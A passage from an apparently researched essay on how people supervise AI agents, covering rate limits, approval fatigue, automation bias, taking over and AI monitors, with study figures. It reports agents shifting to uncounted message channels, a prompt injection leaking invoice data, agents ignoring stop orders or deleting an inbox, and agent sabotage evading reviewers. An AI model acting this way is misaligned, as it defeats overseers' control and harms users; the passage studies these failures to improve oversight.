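Agents may also shift their activity to something the limit doesn't count, much as OpenAI's agents found a new way to exchange messages. A spending limit is harder to avoid if it covers the combined spending of all of a firm's agents and the bank enforces it, because the agents can't change the bank's settings.

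Stopping an agent can itself cause damage. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither system, whereas a trader still owns the same shares when a market pauses. Designers can reduce this risk by allowing pauses only between complete steps and by setting the strictest limits on irreversible actions, such as payments.

A rate limit works without anyone having to judge whether an action is harmful. If the heater chain let its agent order no more than 60 heaters a day, the mistaken order for 360 would take six days, and a clerk would have time to notice the full shelves. The same limit would delay deliveries by days if a cold snap had really emptied the warehouse.

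## People who watch, approve and take over

A daily cap on orders gives the heater chain's clerk time to notice a mistake, but in a faster failure people have to act before the error spreads too far. Suppose the number of systems that rely on a wrong figure doubles every T minutes. One affected system becomes about a thousand after 10T minutes, because 2^10 is 1,024. A team that needs ten minutes to notice the error, find its cause and act can step in before it reaches a thousand systems only if T is longer than one minute.

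The damage also depends on how early the alarm sounds:

systems affected when the team acts = systems affected when the alarm sounds × 2^(response time/T)

If the doubling time T is two minutes and the team acts ten minutes after the alarm, 32 systems are affected by then if the alarm sounded at the first one. If it sounded only at the 64th, 2,048 are affected. Real failures slow down as fewer unaffected systems remain, so the formula applies only to the early stages.

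When actions need a person's approval, they wait until it is given, so the limit is the reviewer's attention rather than time. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, found that people with well-organised evidence took a median of 33 seconds to judge an agent's request. At that pace, a reviewer working without breaks could make about 108 decisions an hour. If each agent asked for approval 30 times an hour, one reviewer could serve three agents but not four.

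Even one agent can write faster than a person can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about five.

### Watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work or keeps track of what is happening, so the operator is least prepared when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents. Bainbridge also cited research by Norman Mackworth as evidence that even motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

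In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a defect that the checks missed. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

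A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also differed in difficulty, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Part of this difference is probably the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects, and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

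A clearer display can save time without making people more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. People found errors faster with a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In the first study, one participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when there were only two.

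Supervisors may also accept a machine's suggestion against their better judgment, which psychologists call automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. When the model was right and the physician wrong, a supporting citation raised the share of physicians who accepted the correction from 34% to 77%. But a citation also cut the share who kept a correct answer when the model was wrong, from 92% to 35%.

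Citations therefore gain 43 percentage points in the first situation and lose 57 in the second. If those are the only two kinds of disagreement, citations improve the physicians' answers overall only when the model is right in more than 57% of them. A model may be right in well over 57% of disagreements in ordinary work and in far fewer when its data feed fails. The comparison may also overstate the effect of the citation, because wrong advice that has a supporting source may be more plausible even without the citation.

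According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they were busy, as they would be during a cascade.

### Approving

Requiring approval makes a person look at every action, but the person may still approve bad ones. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these.

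A second group decided on only 10 actions, because an AI model had already cleared the other eight. They spent about 12 seconds on each decision, compared with 8 seconds in the first group, but let through 46% of the seven. They were no stricter, despite having fewer requests and spending more time on each. The session lasted about 11 minutes, so it could not test how people behave after hours of such requests. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help. In the first group, for example, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach.

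A third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never". When asked to decide on overreach under those rules, they approved 67% of it. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the first, after statistical adjustment. Some of its members joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison.

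Outside the laboratory, many people stop reviewing requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. At 33 seconds each, 300 requests would take nearly three hours. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Repeated approval is therefore weak evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that they may approve out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving.

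Even an attentive reviewer can miss a fault that comes from a combination of actions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file's contents came from.

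Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied how much the reviewers saw. The last column is calculated from the median times:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | Decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds | 221 |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds | 154 |
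| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds | 93 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds | 108 |

Giving reviewers more information helped, but it more than halved the number of requests they could handle. Stating the combined effect produced an adjusted gain of 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, with a plausible range from a loss of 3.8 to a gain of 19.7. Stating it didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the combined view.

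Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, whereas a real reviewer might see one unsafe request in a thousand. At the rates in the last row, that reviewer would refuse about 142 legitimate requests for each unsafe one received, and would still approve the unsafe one about a quarter of the time. People would probably refuse less often once they learned how rare unsafe requests were, but they might then approve more of the unsafe ones.

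*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask people to approve a whole plan instead of each step. This cuts the number of requests and lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together, as long as the agent keeps to the plan. But one agent's plan or log won't show how actions combine across several firms, as the heater firms' orders did.

### Taking over

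A supervisor who has noticed a problem still has to stop the agent. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Revoking an agent's access to the mailbox works even if the agent ignores the instructions in its prompt.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) collected incidents of this kind. In 54 of them, users regained control late or had no chance to step in, because the agent acted too fast or never paused for approval. In 25 others, the agent carried on or made matters worse after the user objected. In 17, it continued after the user tried to interrupt it. The collection includes only incidents in which something went wrong, so the counts don't show how often people stop an agent successfully.

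People who take over also need the skill to do the work themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies from several fields to argue that long use of AI erodes skill and critical thinking. The evidence for AI agents is still thin, and a good deal of it is self-reported. For example, one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty". If the effect is real, it weakens the programming skill that was associated with better results in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where experience with agents was not.

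A person who takes over without knowing the cause can spread the failure, as the attempted repair at Knight Capital did. Stopping a system is usually safer than repairing it while it runs, unless stopping it would leave work half done.

A person can help by spotting errors and leaving the repair to agents. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a scientist worked with a lead agent and several others on three experiments. The scientist detected between 12% and 26% of the errors that the other agents had introduced, often by looking at plots and judging whether the results made physical sense. Agents more often diagnosed problems from code and logs, and the scientist rarely made the fix. This division of labour suits a laboratory where the agents still work, but it would suit a cascade less well, because the agents making the repair may be relying on the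 same wrong figure.

### What improves the results

Researchers have tested some remedies in experiments. Others rest on expert advice or on accident reports.

Long and colleagues gave 16 developers a planning tool and a dashboard that showed what each coding agent was doing and which ones needed an answer. The developers finished 5.7 of 6 tasks on average instead of 4.2, and ran 3.3 agents at once at peak instead of 2.3. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment measured how well people keep several agents busy, but it didn't test how well they catch mistakes because the developers didn't have to review the code.

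Some evidence also supports having reviewers reach their own judgment before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people agreed more readily with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming a view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. They abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a wrong one after right advice in 29. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The rate isn't comparable with the physicians' figures because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right.

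The order may matter less than this suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. It also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

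Feedback looks promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every programmer received the feedback, so practice may account for some or all of the rise. Reid and colleagues propose regularly planting errors for reviewers to find, which would give them this kind of feedback. The planted errors might have to be frequent, because the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly.

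One reason to let supervisors stop a system without asking permission is that failures can spread quickly. If the number of affected systems doubles every minute, it grows eightfold during a three-minute wait for a manager's consent. There is also precedent in the aircraft carrier rule that lets a junior sailor halt a landing. The drawback is more unnecessary stops, and staff who expect to be blamed for those will hesitate even if they have formal authority.

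Rehearsing shutdowns saves minutes in the same way and can reveal an off-switch that doesn't work. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for restoring the EC2 manager and lost nearly two hours finding one. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate friction to interfaces. They draw on research into other kinds of automation but do not test these measures on people who supervise AI agents.

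Making one person answerable across organisations is also still a proposal. None of the five heater firms can pause its rivals' pricing agents, but the firms could agree to give one person the power to pause all the agents at once. That person would need to see every firm's prices and have a contract that made the pause binding. Competition authorities might reasonably ask whether the firms were also using this arrangement to coordinate in other ways.

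### How many agents can people follow?

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that people can supervise only a small group of agents, "perhaps fewer than ten", and that governments should outlaw large swarms. He gives no measurements to support the number, but it is consistent with what developers do. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users, of whom eight typically ran three coding agents at once and most had never run more than five.

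One of the 14 delegated small, isolated jobs to 20 agents, which suggests that the limit depends on how much attention each agent needs. Waymo's remote workers could keep up with the cars' requests for help until the power cut caused too many at once. Interactions between agents are harder to supervise than individual agents, because the number of pairs that might influence each other grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while the 1,200 in OpenAI's test formed about 719,000.

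The main alternative is to have AI monitors watch the agents and report to people. Davenport notes that a Google DeepMind paper relies on agents to monitor one another but admits that nobody yet knows how to make this work. He would rather have people do the monitoring and keep the number of agents small enough for them to supervise. His objection is strongest if the monitors make the same mistakes as the agents, as some models do when they grade answers.

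*SEAM* (2026) provides data for estimating how much such shared mistakes matter. It reports tests in which models worked as agents operating a computer, and separately judged whether to stop or proceed with the same harmful tasks. As a reviewer, GLM-5.3-Flash would have stopped 405 of the 450 tasks. As an agent, it went through with 202 of the 450, including 164 that it would have stopped as a reviewer. If it had served as its own monitor, the other 38 would still have got through. If its mistakes in the two roles had been unrelated, about 20 would have got through.

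Shared errors therefore nearly doubled what the monitor would have missed, but the monitor would still have prevented about four-fifths of the harm. Other models would have been worse monitors, and the weakest of the five configurations would have let through 165 of 354 harmful actions. These counts leave out how often the monitor would have stopped harmless tasks, and each false alarm takes up a supervisor's attention.

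A monitor that only warns people depends on them to act on the warning. The AI model in Yan's experiment referred all seven overreach actions to people, who approved 46% of them. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. OpenAI's staff likewise let a test continue after an alert, weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

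A monitor can avoid both problems if it uses different evidence from the agent and can block actions itself. Hossain and colleagues built one that records which files an agent made from which others and does not use the agent's own account of its work. It detected 89% of 120 violations in test cases the researchers had written. When it could also block actions, the rate of unsafe effects fell from 43% to 5% for one agent, which completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. Such a monitor can enforce only written rules, and it needs a reliable record of every file, which no firm has for its competitors' agents. Where it works, people can concentrate on deciding whether to restart, and they can take their time because the error has stopped spreading.
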